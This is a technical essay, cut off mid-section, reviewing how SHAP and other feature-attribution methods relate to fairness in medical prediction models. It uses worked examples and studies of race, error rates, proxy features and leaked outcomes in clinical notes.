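The interventional (or "marginal") version fills in the unknown features from other patients' records, regardless of the known features' values. The conditional (or "observational") version fills them in from patients who share those values. The two versions agree only when the features are independent of one another (Sarpong and Commey 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*), and features in medical records hardly ever are. Both versions are called SHAP. According to Chen and colleagues, the original SHAP paper defined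 the conditional version but suggested the interventional one as a practical approximation. TreeSHAP, a fast method for models built from decision trees, now comes in both versions.

### A model that ignores race

Suppose R is recorded race and Z is insurance type, each coded 0 or 1. Half of all patients have R = 1, half have Z = 1, and the two values agree for 90% of patients. The model's score is 0.2 × Z, so it does not depend on R. A patient with R = 1 and Z = 1 gets a score of 0.20, while the average score is 0.10. The credits for race and insurance must add up to the difference, 0.10.

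| What the software knows about the patient | Expected score, interventional | Expected score, conditional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Race only | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Insurance only | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The versions differ only when the software knows race and has to fill in insurance. The interventional version draws from patients in general, half of whom have Z = 1. The conditional version draws from patients with R = 1, and 90% of them have Z = 1, which gives 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The credits follow from the table:

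- Race, interventional: ½(0.10 − 0.10) + ½(0.20 − 0.20) = 0
- Insurance, interventional: ½(0.20 − 0.10) + ½(0.20 − 0.10) = 0.10
- Race, conditional: ½(0.18 − 0.10) + ½(0.20 − 0.20) = 0.04
- Insurance, conditional: ½(0.20 − 0.10) + ½(0.20 − 0.18) = 0.06

Both versions are correct. An auditor who wants to know whether the software reads the race field needs the interventional answer. Its value of zero is consistent with a counterfactual test, since changing R from 1 to 0 in the record leaves the score at 0.20. But that answer alone doesn't show that patients with R = 1 score 0.18 on average, while patients with R = 0 score 0.02.

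The conditional credit of 0.04 reflects that gap, but a reader could mistake it for evidence that the model used race, which isn't one of its inputs. The size of the credit is also hard to interpret because it depends on which other columns are in the data. If the analyst adds a postcode column that always matches insurance type, and the model ignores it, the conditional credit for race drops from 0.04 to about 0.027. Some of the credit goes to postcode, although the model and every patient's score stay the same. The average score in each group is easier to compute and doesn't change when someone adds a column.

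Neither version shows whether the gap is clinically justified, because the arithmetic would be the same if Z were a blood test for a disease more common among patients with R = 1.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found in real medical data that a feature the model does not use can still receive credit. They trained a linear model on records of 25,535 people from an American national health survey to predict death within five years. Its inputs were age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). The interventional version gave BMI no credit, while the conditional version gave it some and gave less to the features the model used, because BMI is correlated with them. A doctor who saw the conditional version's results would naturally conclude that the model had considered the patient's BMI.

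The 2020 paper says this is useful for detecting bias through proxies, but concedes that an ordinary correlation analysis can find proxies too. It argues that the right version depends on the purpose, and supports this with two experiments. In the first, hypothetical loan applicants changed their features to average values, starting with those that contributed most to the prediction according to each ranking. Their predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. In the second, the researchers simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000, and the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40. A hospital checking a vendor's software is mostly in the position of the loan applicant, because it wants to know what that particular model does.

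Both versions have practical weaknesses too. *Towards Cotenable and Causal Shapley Feature Explanations* considers a mortality model that includes height, weight and BMI. BMI depends on height and weight, but the interventional version breaks that link, so the model has to score patients who couldn't exist. The conditional version avoids impossible patients but needs estimates of what similar patients look like. Chen, Covert and colleagues give the example of someone 5.879 feet tall. Few other people in the data will be exactly that height, so the software has to accept approximate matches or train another model to fill the gaps. The errors in these estimates are hard to measure, and I expect them to be worst for small racial groups, which have the fewest patients to match.

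Some software uses a single baseline patient instead, often one with every feature set to zero. Chen, Covert and colleagues show, using a linear model that includes sex, that the credit a feature gets can then depend on how the data code it. A man gets no credit for sex if the data code men as 0, but a credit of −10 if they code men as 1, even though his prediction is the same. Likewise, if a hospital codes White patients as 0 and uses the all-zeros baseline, race will get zero credit for every White patient, however heavily the model relies on it.

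Both Chen papers and the survey by Sarpong and Commey support requiring disclosure of how feature attributions were calculated. Chen and colleagues want any analysis based on Shapley values to report the version, the baseline data and the estimation method. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist because, they argue, every attribution method depends on assumptions. Without these details, a committee reading a SHAP chart can't tell what the number beside race measures.

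### Equal treatment and unequal errors

Even a perfectly documented attribution does not show whether the model makes more mistakes for one group. Suppose a rule flags patients for extra care if they have made at least four past visits. Among patients who are ill, 80% of group A and 50% of group B have made at least four visits, perhaps because people in group B find it harder to get appointments. These percentages are the rule's sensitivity, or true positive rate, in each group. Race is not an input, so its interventional credit is zero for everyone.

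The hospital could lower the cut-off to three visits for group B and keep it at four for group A. If 80% of ill patients in group B have made at least three visits, this makes the sensitivity equal. Race is now an input and appears in the explanation. Suppose the groups are the same size, 30% of all patients have four or more visits, and another 10% have exactly three, half of them in group B. The new rule then flags 35% of patients. If the output is 1 for flagged patients and 0 for the rest, the interventional credit for race for a patient in group B with three visits is ½(0.40 − 0.35) + ½(1 − 0.50) = 0.275. The visits get the remaining 0.375.

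| Rule | Sensitivity, group A | Sensitivity, group B | Race credit for a group B patient with three visits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four visits for everyone | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| Four for group A, three for group B | 80% | 80% | 0.275 |

Attribution to race is neither necessary nor sufficient for unequal errors. An auditor who checked for attribution to race would pass the rule that misses half the ill patients in group B and object to the rule that corrects this.

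Equal sensitivity is only one part of fairness. The lower cut-off also flags more healthy patients in group B, so the false positive rates may still differ between the groups, which would violate equalized odds. Whether the lower cut-off narrows or widens this difference depends on how often healthy people in each group visit, which the attribution doesn't show either.

Because visits are correlated with race, the conditional version might give race some credit under the original rule with the percentages in the table, but it doesn't do so reliably. Suppose each group has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill. The rule flags 80 ill and 120 healthy patients in group A, and 50 ill and 150 healthy patients in group B. Each group has 200 flags, so knowing a patient's race doesn't change the expected result. In an explanation with only race and visits, the conditional credit for race is therefore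 zero, even though sensitivity is 80% in group A and 50% in group B.

Race can also receive credit when error rates are equal. The ward alarm from the earlier fairness table had identical error rates in both groups but went off for 24% of group A and 17% of group B, because more patients in group A were deteriorating. An explanation that included race and the risk score would give race a conditional credit of +1.75 percentage points in group A and −1.75 in group B.

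The attribution formula includes the model's output and the patient's features but not whether the patient was ill, and error rates can't be calculated without that. Chen, Covert and colleagues mention variants that divide up the model's error instead of its output. These use the true outcomes and might help to find which feature makes the model worse for some patients. But anyone who has the outcomes can first calculate each group's error rates directly.

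In their survey of more than 300 publications, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) also hold that a fair explanation doesn't make a model fair and that post hoc methods can't certify fairness. Developers can make explanations look fair while the model discriminates. The survey nonetheless gives a reason to care about attributions when the errors are equal, since people can object to how a decision was made as well as to its result. For example, the revised rule turns away a group A patient with three visits, who might say that race should never decide who gets help. The attribution is relevant to that serious objection, but the objection isn't about unequal errors.

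### What attributions can't guarantee

Attributions may be more informative about the large models hospitals buy than about these toy models, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this is not guaranteed for a wide class of models.

Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the credits add up to the patient's output minus the baseline average. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the credit it would get from its own function alone. Interventional SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the model's slopes along a path from the baseline to the patient. The conditional version of SHAP is not linear in this sense. In the insurance example, it gave race a credit of 0.04 even though race contributed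 nothing to the sum.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a ward score would rise or fall if this patient's lactate went up slightly, and has only the attribution to go on. The theorem concerns how well any such test can do in the worst case, across all the models that might have produced the attribution:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 50% for each, which already reaches this limit. No method of reading the attribution can guarantee anything better.

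If a model has one input, and the patient scores 62 while the average is 20, completeness forces that input's credit to be 42, the difference between the two scores. The credit is 42 whether the score is rising or falling at the patient's value. For models with many inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that any credit can occur with any model behaviour near the patient. They keep the model fixed close to the patient and change it further away, where some of the baseline data lie, until the credit reaches the required value.

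The proof has two main assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around the patient's value, with some baseline data outside the range the auditor cares about. Second, the family of possible models must be flexible enough to combine the behaviour in question with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but linear models, which most attribution methods describe correctly, are not.

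A yes-or-no race field therefore falls outside the theorem, but a single patient's attribution can still mislead. Suppose the score is R × (Z − 0.75), where R is the race field and R and Z are now independent, each equal to 1 half the time. Being in the R = 1 group adds 0.25 to the score for patients with Z = 1 and subtracts 0.75 for patients with Z = 0. For a patient with R = 1 and Z = 1, the two orders in which SHAP can add the features contribute −0.0625 and +0.0625 to race's attribution, so it is zero in either version of SHAP. Yet changing that patient's race entry would lower the score by 0.25. An auditor who looked at more patients would notice that race affects the score, because its attribution is −0.25 when R = 1 and Z = 0.

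Bilodeau and colleagues also looked beyond the worst case by training ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tabular data and three of images. They tested whether attributions could show if the output was sensitive to a feature, and which direction of change in the feature raised the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods, such as taking the model's slope at the input's own values, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The datasets covered subjects like wine, credit and handwritten digits, and none contained patient records. The experiments are therefore evidence that the problem occurs in ordinary trained networks, but they do not measure how often it occurs in hospitals.

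Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials that concluded that rules with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the trial's overall hazard ratio, a measure of how treatment changed survival. In general, a Shapley value near zero doesn't establish that a feature has no effect on the output, and a positive value doesn't mean that raising the feature would raise the output.

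Their alternative is to run the model many times with changed inputs and see how the output changes. They calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the models that react to a ten-pixel watermark on an image, without wrongly flagging any that don't. This assumes a known limit on how sharply the output can change, and the number of runs needed grows very quickly as more features change together. For a yes-or-no race field, two runs per patient are enough.

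*Sum-of-Parts (2023)* proves a different impossibility result, that a single group of correlated features makes standard attribution fail even for very simple functions. It suggests giving credit to groups of features instead of individual ones. In the insurance example, race and insurance together would get 0.10 in either version of SHAP, so the two versions would no longer disagree. But grouping the features would not help an auditor separate the effect of race from that of insurance.

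### Does medicine need explainable AI?

Two papers in 2021 argued that medicine had put too much faith in explanations. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current methods are unlikely to produce trust, transparency or less bias when clinicians use them to make decisions about individual patients. It recommends rigorous validation on the developer's own data and elsewhere, and advises against requiring explainability. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar case to regulators. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) answers seven criticisms of the field, including Ghassemi and colleagues' point about individual patients. Cinà worked part-time for Pacmed, a medical AI company, during the research.

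Babic and colleagues' main criticism is that post hoc explanations give "ersatz understanding". As they describe it, a second, simpler model imitates the outputs of the black box, and the doctor reads an explanation of the simpler model that may not be true of the original. This describes some methods well, such as LIME, which fits a simple model around one patient. It is less accurate for SHAP, because software can compute interventional values exactly from the model itself when that model is built from decision trees. The insurance example suggests that understanding can also be false when the software computes the number correctly, because the reader may take it for the answer to a different question. That is no better for the doctor, and a more accurate approximation wouldn't fix it.

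Critics also complain that a tiny change in the input, such as a few pixels, can produce a very different explanation. Cinà and colleagues respond that every technology has ways of failing and that people can learn to allow for them. I think instability is a defect only when the explanation changes and the model's behaviour doesn't. If a rule flags patients once they reach four visits, the explanation should change abruptly between three and four. Disagreement between methods is harder to excuse. Sarpong and Commey describe a comparison of six attribution methods across four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A doctor who sees only one method's explanation can't tell what the other five would have shown.

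Cinà and colleagues argue that, for individual patients, the criticism applies mainly to images. A highlighted patch may cover a kidney, but nobody knows whether the model is responding to the kidney or to something else in the patch. In a health record, they say, each feature has a clear meaning, so a doctor who sees that BMI and glucose were important can judge whether the output is sensible.

The distinction is real, but BMI is a poor example of it. In the mortality model above, the conditional version gave credit to BMI even though the model had never received it. Doctors know what BMI means, but they may not know what a credit to BMI means. A sensible-looking list can also accompany an unfair model, as with the algorithm that predicted cost instead of need. Cinà and colleagues' argument works best for flaws that contradict medical knowledge, such as a negative credit for asthma in a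 pneumonia model. Experiments can test whether doctors at the bedside catch such flaws.

The critics have the stronger argument about validation, but not if it is framed as a choice between validation and explanation. Babic and colleagues compare medical AI to drugs. Many doctors know little about the trials behind a drug, but they reasonably rely on regulators and other experts to have examined it. Cinà and colleagues prefer to compare medical AI to X-ray machines, which only trained people may operate because the machines can fail in ways that somebody has to control.

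Neither comparison fits very well. A tablet is the same in every hospital, whereas the Epic index did much worse at one campus than at another, so approval based on results elsewhere is less reassuring for a model than for a drug. But a feature attribution wouldn't have predicted that drop. The operator of an X-ray machine needs to know when the machine is likely to be wrong, and local testing shows this better than a list of inputs for each patient. In a 2020 talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi asked for this kind of transparency, which would warn doctors when the training population or data make a model unreliable.

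Cinà and colleagues reply that trials are slow and expensive, and often enrol patients unlike those in ordinary practice. They suggest using explanations to reject implausible models before a trial begins. The pneumonia project supports this suggestion, since ordinary test data would not have exposed the asthma problem. One of the critics, Oakden-Rayner (2021), also considers it implausible that clinical evaluation will happen on the scale required, in *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, a doctoral thesis that reprints the "false hope" paper. The thesis describes older software for reading mammograms, which American screening programmes adopted widely in the 1990s and 2000s after good early results, but which brought no clinical benefit. Oakden-Rayner recommends better testing before deployment, and lists over-reliance on explainability among the causes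 of the gap between early results and practice.

Readable models avoid many of these problems, and people on both sides would like more of them. Cinà and colleagues recommend a simple model wherever possible and cite a stroke score that matched the most accurate machine learning methods. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, go further, arguing that a less accurate but more interpretable system may sometimes be better for patients, because human factors can prevent an accurate black box from helping them. That could be true on a particular ward, but someone would have to measure it there.

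Babic and colleagues would accept some loss of accuracy only when a model helps allocate a scarce treatment. If a hospital has too few dialysis machines and uses a model to decide who gets one, they want the model to be interpretable, with the procedure and reasons fixed in advance. This is a good argument about procedure, because patients can see the rule and contest it. But an interpretable model doesn't ensure equal error rates across groups. The four-visit rule is very easy to read, yet it misses half of the ill patients in group B.

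Finally, Cinà and colleagues argue that people need explanations to keep control of a technology that can spread very quickly. This assumes that the person in control has the time and authority to disagree with the model. In a *Lancet* viewpoint summarised in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce human review of medical AI to quick approvals. They offer no measurements, but the concern is reasonable because an explanation doesn't give a busy nurse the time or authority to overrule an alarm.

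### What both sides would use explanations for

These papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Ghassemi and colleagues confine their claim to current methods and to decisions about individual patients. Benjamin Wald's account of Ghassemi's 2020 talk ends by recommending explanations for auditing and monitoring models, to catch flaws and biases. Babic and colleagues accept that researchers may use post hoc explanations to form hypotheses or improve a system. Cinà and colleagues agree that explanations can't replace validation and that the methods may not be mature enough for guidelines to require them. *Clinical deployment environments*, a paper on putting machine learning into health services, also acknowledges that explanations can't yet settle whether a recommendation is correct, but still gives them priority for troubleshooting, risk management and audits.

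They still disagree about whether a doctor should see an explanation for each patient, but none claims that an explanation can establish that a model is fair.

Using explanations for audits is easier to defend, because an auditor can test what an explanation suggests before acting on it. In the study of vital signs and race, SHAP pointed to the pulse oximeter, and the researchers checked this by substituting arterial measurements. That comparison would probably have exposed a misleading attribution, with only some work wasted, but a doctor deciding about one patient tonight can't run it.

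Averages can still mislead an auditor. They can hide effects on particular groups, as *Summarize with Caution (2022)* warns, and positive and negative credits can cancel out. In the insurance example, the conditional credit for race is +0.04 for every patient with R = 1 and −0.04 for every patient with R = 0. The average over all patients is zero, although one group's scores are nine times as high as the other's.

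## Explanations tested on patient-record models

Researchers can compute explanations and error rates for the same model and check whether they change together. The most direct test is to change a model's fairness on purpose and compare its SHAP charts before and after. If feature rankings tracked unfairness, making the model much fairer should noticeably change its chart.

### One model, before and after a fairness constraint

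Anderson and Visweswaran ran this test on three datasets. The first contains data on feverish children used to build UTICalc, the infection calculator that once had a race term. It has seven yes-or-no inputs, including race. The second is the COMPAS data on reoffending, with nine inputs. The third covers patients with atrial fibrillation who take blood thinners, and has 210 inputs for predicting major bleeding within a year.

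On each dataset they trained a logistic regression, a neural network and two models built from many decision trees (a random forest and XGBoost). They then retrained all four under a constraint that pushes a model towards equalized odds between Black and non-Black people. They measured unfairness as the gap between the groups in true positive rates or in false positive rates, whichever was larger. A value of 0.3 means the larger gap is 30 percentage points.

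On the infection data, the gaps fell from 0.294–0.536, depending on the model, to 0.033–0.159. On COMPAS, they fell from 0.309–0.401 to 0.029–0.065. The bleeding models had gaps of at most 0.077 to begin with and at most 0.044 afterwards.

This fairness is worthless for the neural network on the infection data, because the network achieves it by flagging almost nobody. That keeps true and false positive rates near zero in both groups, which comes close to equalized odds. The network's true positive rate fell from about 0.53 to 0.01. The published figures imply that 138 of the 387 children in the test set had an infection, and that the network detected 73 of them before the constraint and 2 after it. The random forest's true positive rate fell from 0.68 to 0.57 and XGBoost's from 0.46 to 0.38. Logistic regression detected slightly more infections than before, but only half of its alarms were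 correct, down from two-thirds.

Anderson and Visweswaran then ranked the inputs by the average size of their SHAP credit and compared the rankings before and after, using Spearman's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if the order stays the same and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Each cell below gives the correlation for everyone, then for Black people, then for non-Black people.

| | Urinary infection | COMPAS | Bleeding |
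| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.96 / 0.89 / 0.96 | 0.95 / 0.97 / 0.90 | 0.96 / 0.96 / 0.95 |
| Random forest | 0.93 / 0.96 / 0.86 | 0.85 / 0.72 / 0.87 | 0.93 / 0.94 / 0.84 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 / 0.82 / 0.89 | 0.88 / 0.87 / 0.80 | 0.95 / 0.95 / 0.82 |
| Neural network | 0.61 / 0.57 / 0.75 | 0.67 / 0.80 / 0.70 | 0.91 / 0.92 / 0.76 |

With *n* inputs, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the number of places each input moved. For seven inputs this simplifies to 1 − Σd²/56, so a correlation of 0.96 means that only two neighbouring inputs swapped places.

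For the infection model based on logistic regression, the gap fell from at least 0.294 to at most 0.159, while the overall ranking changed by a single swap. On COMPAS, the gap for logistic regression fell from at least 0.309 to at most 0.065, and the correlation was still 0.95. Comparing the two rankings would not have shown that the second model was much fairer. The infection network's ranking changed the most in the table, but the network had also stopped working. Rankings ignore the size of the credits, so race could have lost much of its credit without losing its place, and the full SHAP values might reveal more.

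Anderson and Visweswaran stress the opposite finding, that fairness constraints can significantly alter the rankings, sometimes differently for each racial group. The larger shifts in the neural networks support this, but the paper's significance test doesn't. The test checks whether the two rankings could be unrelated, and the paper treats a failure to rule that out as evidence that the rankings differ. With seven inputs, a ranking could count as stable under the strictest version of the test only if at most one neighbouring pair had swapped. The paper therefore reports a correlation of 0.89 on the infection data as a significant difference, but 0.76 on the bleeding data, which has 210 inputs, as stable.

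The bleeding results are harder to trust because the test set seems to contain far more bleeding cases than the original data. Only about 560 of the 24,468 patients (2.3%) bled, but the accuracy figures for logistic regression imply that about half of the 15,959 test records, nearly 8,000, were bleeding cases. Presumably the researchers copied or synthesised cases to balance the data. If versions of the same patient ended up in both the training and the test data, a flexible model could score almost perfectly by recognising them. That could explain why the random forest, XGBoost and the neural network all reach an AUROC of 0.99 or more. These results are poor evidence that a hospital can add a fairness constraint without losing accuracy.

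### Importance and unfairness side by side

Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2022) looked for a general relationship between a model's explanations and its fairness in *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*. They trained five neural networks on 43,005 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital to predict death in hospital. To test the attribution methods, they removed the features each method ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how much accuracy fell. ArchDetect did best. It ranked demographic features among the most important, and the researchers took this as a reason to worry about fairness. But when they measured AUROC by group, they found the models "quite fair across ethnic groups".

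They then plotted the importance of age, ethnicity, gender, marital status and insurance type against the lowest AUROC among the groups that each feature defines. If importance signalled unfairness, the more important features should have had lower minimum AUROCs. This pattern appeared for two related methods, DeepLift and DeepLiftShap, and for one of three fairness measures. It was not clear for ArchDetect, the method that had best identified the features the models needed.

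Each plot has only five points, and much of the pattern comes from age, which is the most important feature and has the largest gap. These models rely on age because older patients die more often, and AUROC was lower in groups with higher mortality (the correlation was −0.92). The same pattern could therefore appear in a model that uses age appropriately.

*Refocusing algorithmic fairness on feature-level bias* (Parsons, Girwar and colleagues, 2026) makes a better case for looking at features. This Dutch study used groups of diagnoses to predict hospital admission in the following year for 112,872 general-practice patients. Its main logistic regression missed 33.3% of admissions among Dutch patients and 34.9% among patients with a non-Western migration background, a small gap.

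When Parsons and colleagues trained separate models for the two populations, cancer had a larger weight in the model for non-Western patients. A shared model should then underestimate the risk of non-Western patients with cancer, and cancer should contribute more to the admissions it misses in that group. However, a variant of Shapley values that attributes the model's errors to features, instead of its outputs, showed the reverse. The researchers suggest that non-Western patients may get their cancer diagnoses later, when the disease is more advanced.

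The attributions can't confirm that, though it is worth checking against records of cancer stage. Only 2.6% of non-Western patients had a cancer diagnosis, compared with 5.6% of Dutch patients, and a rarer diagnosis tends to get a smaller average attribution whatever the reason. The model was also weak, since only 18% of the patients it flagged went into hospital.

A shorter list of inputs is not necessarily fairer. In the same study, when Parsons and colleagues cut their inputs from 32 diagnosis groups to the eight with the highest demand for care, the equalized odds ratio, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.90 to 0.82. By contrast, *Machine learning-based mortality prediction in critically ill patients with hypertension* suggests that feature selection may improve fairness.

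### Similar explanations as evidence of fairness

Some developers now cite similar explanations across racial groups as support for a model's fairness. Tran, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer’s disease*, built a model to find patients with undiagnosed Alzheimer's in UCLA Health records. They compared the SHAP values of the 20 most important features in White patients with those in African American, Latino and East Asian patients. Most did not differ significantly, which they describe as "reinforcing the fairness" of the predictions.

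Similar SHAP values suggest that the model responds to a feature in the same way in each group, but that can still be unfair, as with the pulse oximeter. A record of memory loss could have a similar problem, because it exists only if the patient mentioned the symptom and a doctor wrote it down. SHAP also explains the model's score, whereas Tran and colleagues made the final classifications fairer partly by choosing a different cut-off for each racial group. A SHAP chart of the score would look the same whatever cut-offs they chose.

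The paper's better evidence is the share of likely cases the model found, which was between 77% and 81% in each of the four groups. In a counterfactual test, changing patients' recorded race while keeping everything else fixed, including the cut-off, altered that share by at most 3%.

Even so, "likely cases" included patients whose only sign was a code for memory loss, which was also the model's second most important input. The feature ranking is useful here because it shows that the model may partly be predicting one of its own inputs. If doctors record memory loss less often in one group, the test will also miss some of that group's undiagnosed patients.

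A table of error rates by group is easier to act on. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) reports that its model missed 38.6% of readmissions among White patients and 38.7% among Black patients. The gap between the best and worst served racial categories was about three percentage points. A committee can see from these figures that the model performs similarly across racial groups but misses nearly four in ten readmissions in each.

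### Explanations that fit some groups worse

An explanation can also be less accurate for one group than for another. This matters most for methods that explain a black-box model with a simpler imitation, such as LIME or a small decision tree. The imitation's fidelity is how closely its outputs match the original model's.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured fidelity by group on four datasets. The largest gaps came from law school data with five racial groups, where LIME's agreement with a neural network was 21 percentage points lower for the worst-served group than on average. For the medical dataset, on deaths in intensive care, they compared men and women, not racial groups, and LIME's corresponding shortfall was under one point. On the same data, a decision tree imitating a logistic regression did worse, with a gap of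 8.1 points in AUROC between the sexes, although the logistic regression's own performance differed by only 3.6 points.

SHAP had no such gap when its explanations used every feature, because the credits it assigns to them then add up exactly to the model's output. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited the explanations to fewer features. This matters in practice because a chart for a busy clinician usually shows only the top few features.

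Balagopalan and colleagues also prove how these errors distort a judgement of fairness. Let B(x) be the original model's output for a patient, E(x) the imitation's output, and ε the difference between them, so that E(x) = B(x) + ε. Averaging within each group and subtracting one group from the other gives

gap in E = gap in B + (average ε in group 1 − average ε in group 2)

Here the gap is the difference between the two groups' alarm rates. Suppose a ward model raises an alarm for 25% of group 1 and 15% of group 2, and the imitation agrees with it for 95% of patients in each group. If every disagreement in group 1 is an alarm the imitation omits, and every disagreement in group 2 is one it adds, the imitation raises an alarm for 20% of both groups. It appears to satisfy demographic parity, although the ward model has a gap of ten percentage points. Equal agreement in both groups doesn't prevent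 this, because the gap also depends on whether the imitation's errors add or remove alarms.

Balagopalan and colleagues could shrink some, but not all, fidelity gaps by training the imitations differently. A committee can avoid the problem by counting the original model's alarms in each group.

### What deleting race leaves behind

Developers often respond to concerns about race by removing it from the inputs. The kidney equation has few other inputs, so removing race leaves little that could stand in for it, but clinical notes contain far more information that could.

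Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, collected nursing notes on nearly 58,000 Black and White patients from hospitals in Boston and New York. They deleted words that stated a patient's race and, in the New York notes, the names of neighbourhoods and hospitals that could reveal it. Models could still predict the patient's self-reported race, with an AUROC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. After the researchers also removed the 25 most predictive remaining words for each race from the Boston notes, the AUROC was still 0.73.

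Some of the clues were medical conditions, such as sickle cell disease and asthma. Others may point to unequal care. Words like "bruising", "reddened" and "pale" predicted that a patient was White, which could mean that nurses miss skin damage on darker skin.

The researchers also showed ten redacted notes to 42 physicians, who identified the patient's race correctly 54% of the time and described about three-quarters of their answers as complete guesses. This suggests that physicians can't easily see the racial information in a redacted note. It isn't a fair comparison between physicians and the model, because the sample was small and the researchers deliberately included four notes that the model had got wrong.

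Adam and colleagues ran a simulation to see whether a model would use this information. They took real notes from 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults, made half the patients eligible for an imaginary treatment, and gave it less often to eligible Black patients. They then trained a model to recommend the treatment from the redacted notes and the patient's eligibility. The treatment gap in the model's recommendations was about 3 percentage points when the gap in the training data was 10 points, and nearly 10 points when it was 30.

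Deleting race therefore didn't stop the model from learning to undertreat Black patients, though it reproduced only about a third of the disparity, perhaps because it couldn't infer race perfectly. But the deletion would make the disparity harder to find with an explanation, because the explanation would attribute race's influence to thousands of ordinary words instead of a single race field. Adam and colleagues argue that even a perfect explanation wouldn't help, because people couldn't tell which of the highlighted words conveyed race. Hospitals that remove race from a model's inputs still need to keep it in a separate file so they can compare recommendations and outcomes between groups.

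### Choosing the fairer of several models

A hospital often has to choose between models of similar accuracy. Before the fairness constraint, all four of Anderson and Visweswaran's infection models had an AUROC of 0.77 or 0.78, but the largest equalized odds gap among them was nearly twice the smallest. Explanations would help the committee choose if they showed which model was fairest.

The most direct test of this idea comes from hate-speech detection, not medicine. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) studied language models that classify online comments as toxic or not. For each comment, they replaced the words for one social group with those for another, such as "black" with "white", and measured how much the output changed. In this counterfactual test, a fairer model's output should change less. They also measured how much importance 16 variants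 of explanation methods assigned to the group words.

Within a single model, the better explanation methods gave the group words more credit in comments where swapping them changed the output more. The researchers then tried to rank different models by the average credit on a validation set of 200 to 500 comments, and checked the rankings against counterfactual results on a separate test set. Some methods did well for some kinds of bias, but none consistently ranked the models as well as simply running the counterfactual test on the validation set. That test ranked the larger language models perfectly. It also often took less computation than the explanation methods.

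Wang and colleagues suggest that methods for reducing bias also change how a model's attributions behave, so the same attribution score can mean different things in two models. That would apply to clinical models too, although the results may not carry over exactly. The analysis may well be harder on clinical text, because redacted nursing notes lack the explicit group words that can be inspected in hate-speech comments.

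They also found that neither explanations nor fairness on the validation set predicted differences in error rates between groups on the test set better than chance, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to rely on measurement instead. Small samples are one likely reason. Suppose a hospital tests an alarm on 50 deteriorating patients from each of two groups, and the alarm's true detection rate is 80% in both. The hospital will still measure a gap of ten percentage points or more about one time in four. It needs more patients, or at least a confidence interval, before it chooses a model based on such a gap.

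### Finding leaked answers before deployment

Explanations have a stronger record at finding inputs that reveal the outcome. In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict from clinical notes whether a patient would go home the day after spine surgery. They used data from 1,956 hospital stays, 438 of which ended the day after surgery, and filtered the notes by time to keep the discharge itself out of the model's input.

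SHAP showed that the model relied heavily on words such as "discharge" and its abbreviation "dc". Staff had often written their plans in the notes before the patient left, so the model could repeat a decision that someone had already made. This would have raised its score on an ordinary accuracy test, because the test notes contained the same phrases.

The researchers masked discharge-related words that had high SHAP values in the training notes and retrained the model. AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.85, and the share of next-day discharges the model identified fell from 68% to 57%. Its probabilities improved, however. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, fell from 0.093 to 0.071 (lower is better).

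The improvement may not be due to SHAP. Cho and colleagues didn't test masking random words, which might also have made the model more cautious. They masked a word only if it was on a list of discharge terms they had drawn up beforehand, so the method could confirm a leak they suspected but not remove one they hadn't thought of. In one of their examples, "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled", masking removes only "tomorrow", and the rest of the phrase still reveals the discharge plan.

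The way they selected notes may have caused another leak. For patients who went home the next day, they kept only notes from the day of surgery. For longer stays, they excluded notes from the day before discharge onwards, which could leave in notes from several days after the operation. A remark about the third day of recovery would show that the patient hadn't gone home on the first, without using any word on the list.

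The audit did not compare racial groups, so it does not show whether either version was fair. A hospital might not need the language model, since a tree-based model using coded data such as procedures and demographics reached an AUROC of 0.95 and a Brier score of 0.042 on the same task.

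## Heat maps and altered images in medical imaging models

SHAP could expose the leaked discharge plans because it highlighted words that a reader could check. Cinà and colleagues observed that a heat map marks a patch of the image without showing what in the patch mattered. Race is especially hard to check for with a heat map, because models can infer it from X-rays and nobody fully understands how.

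### Race in an X-ray

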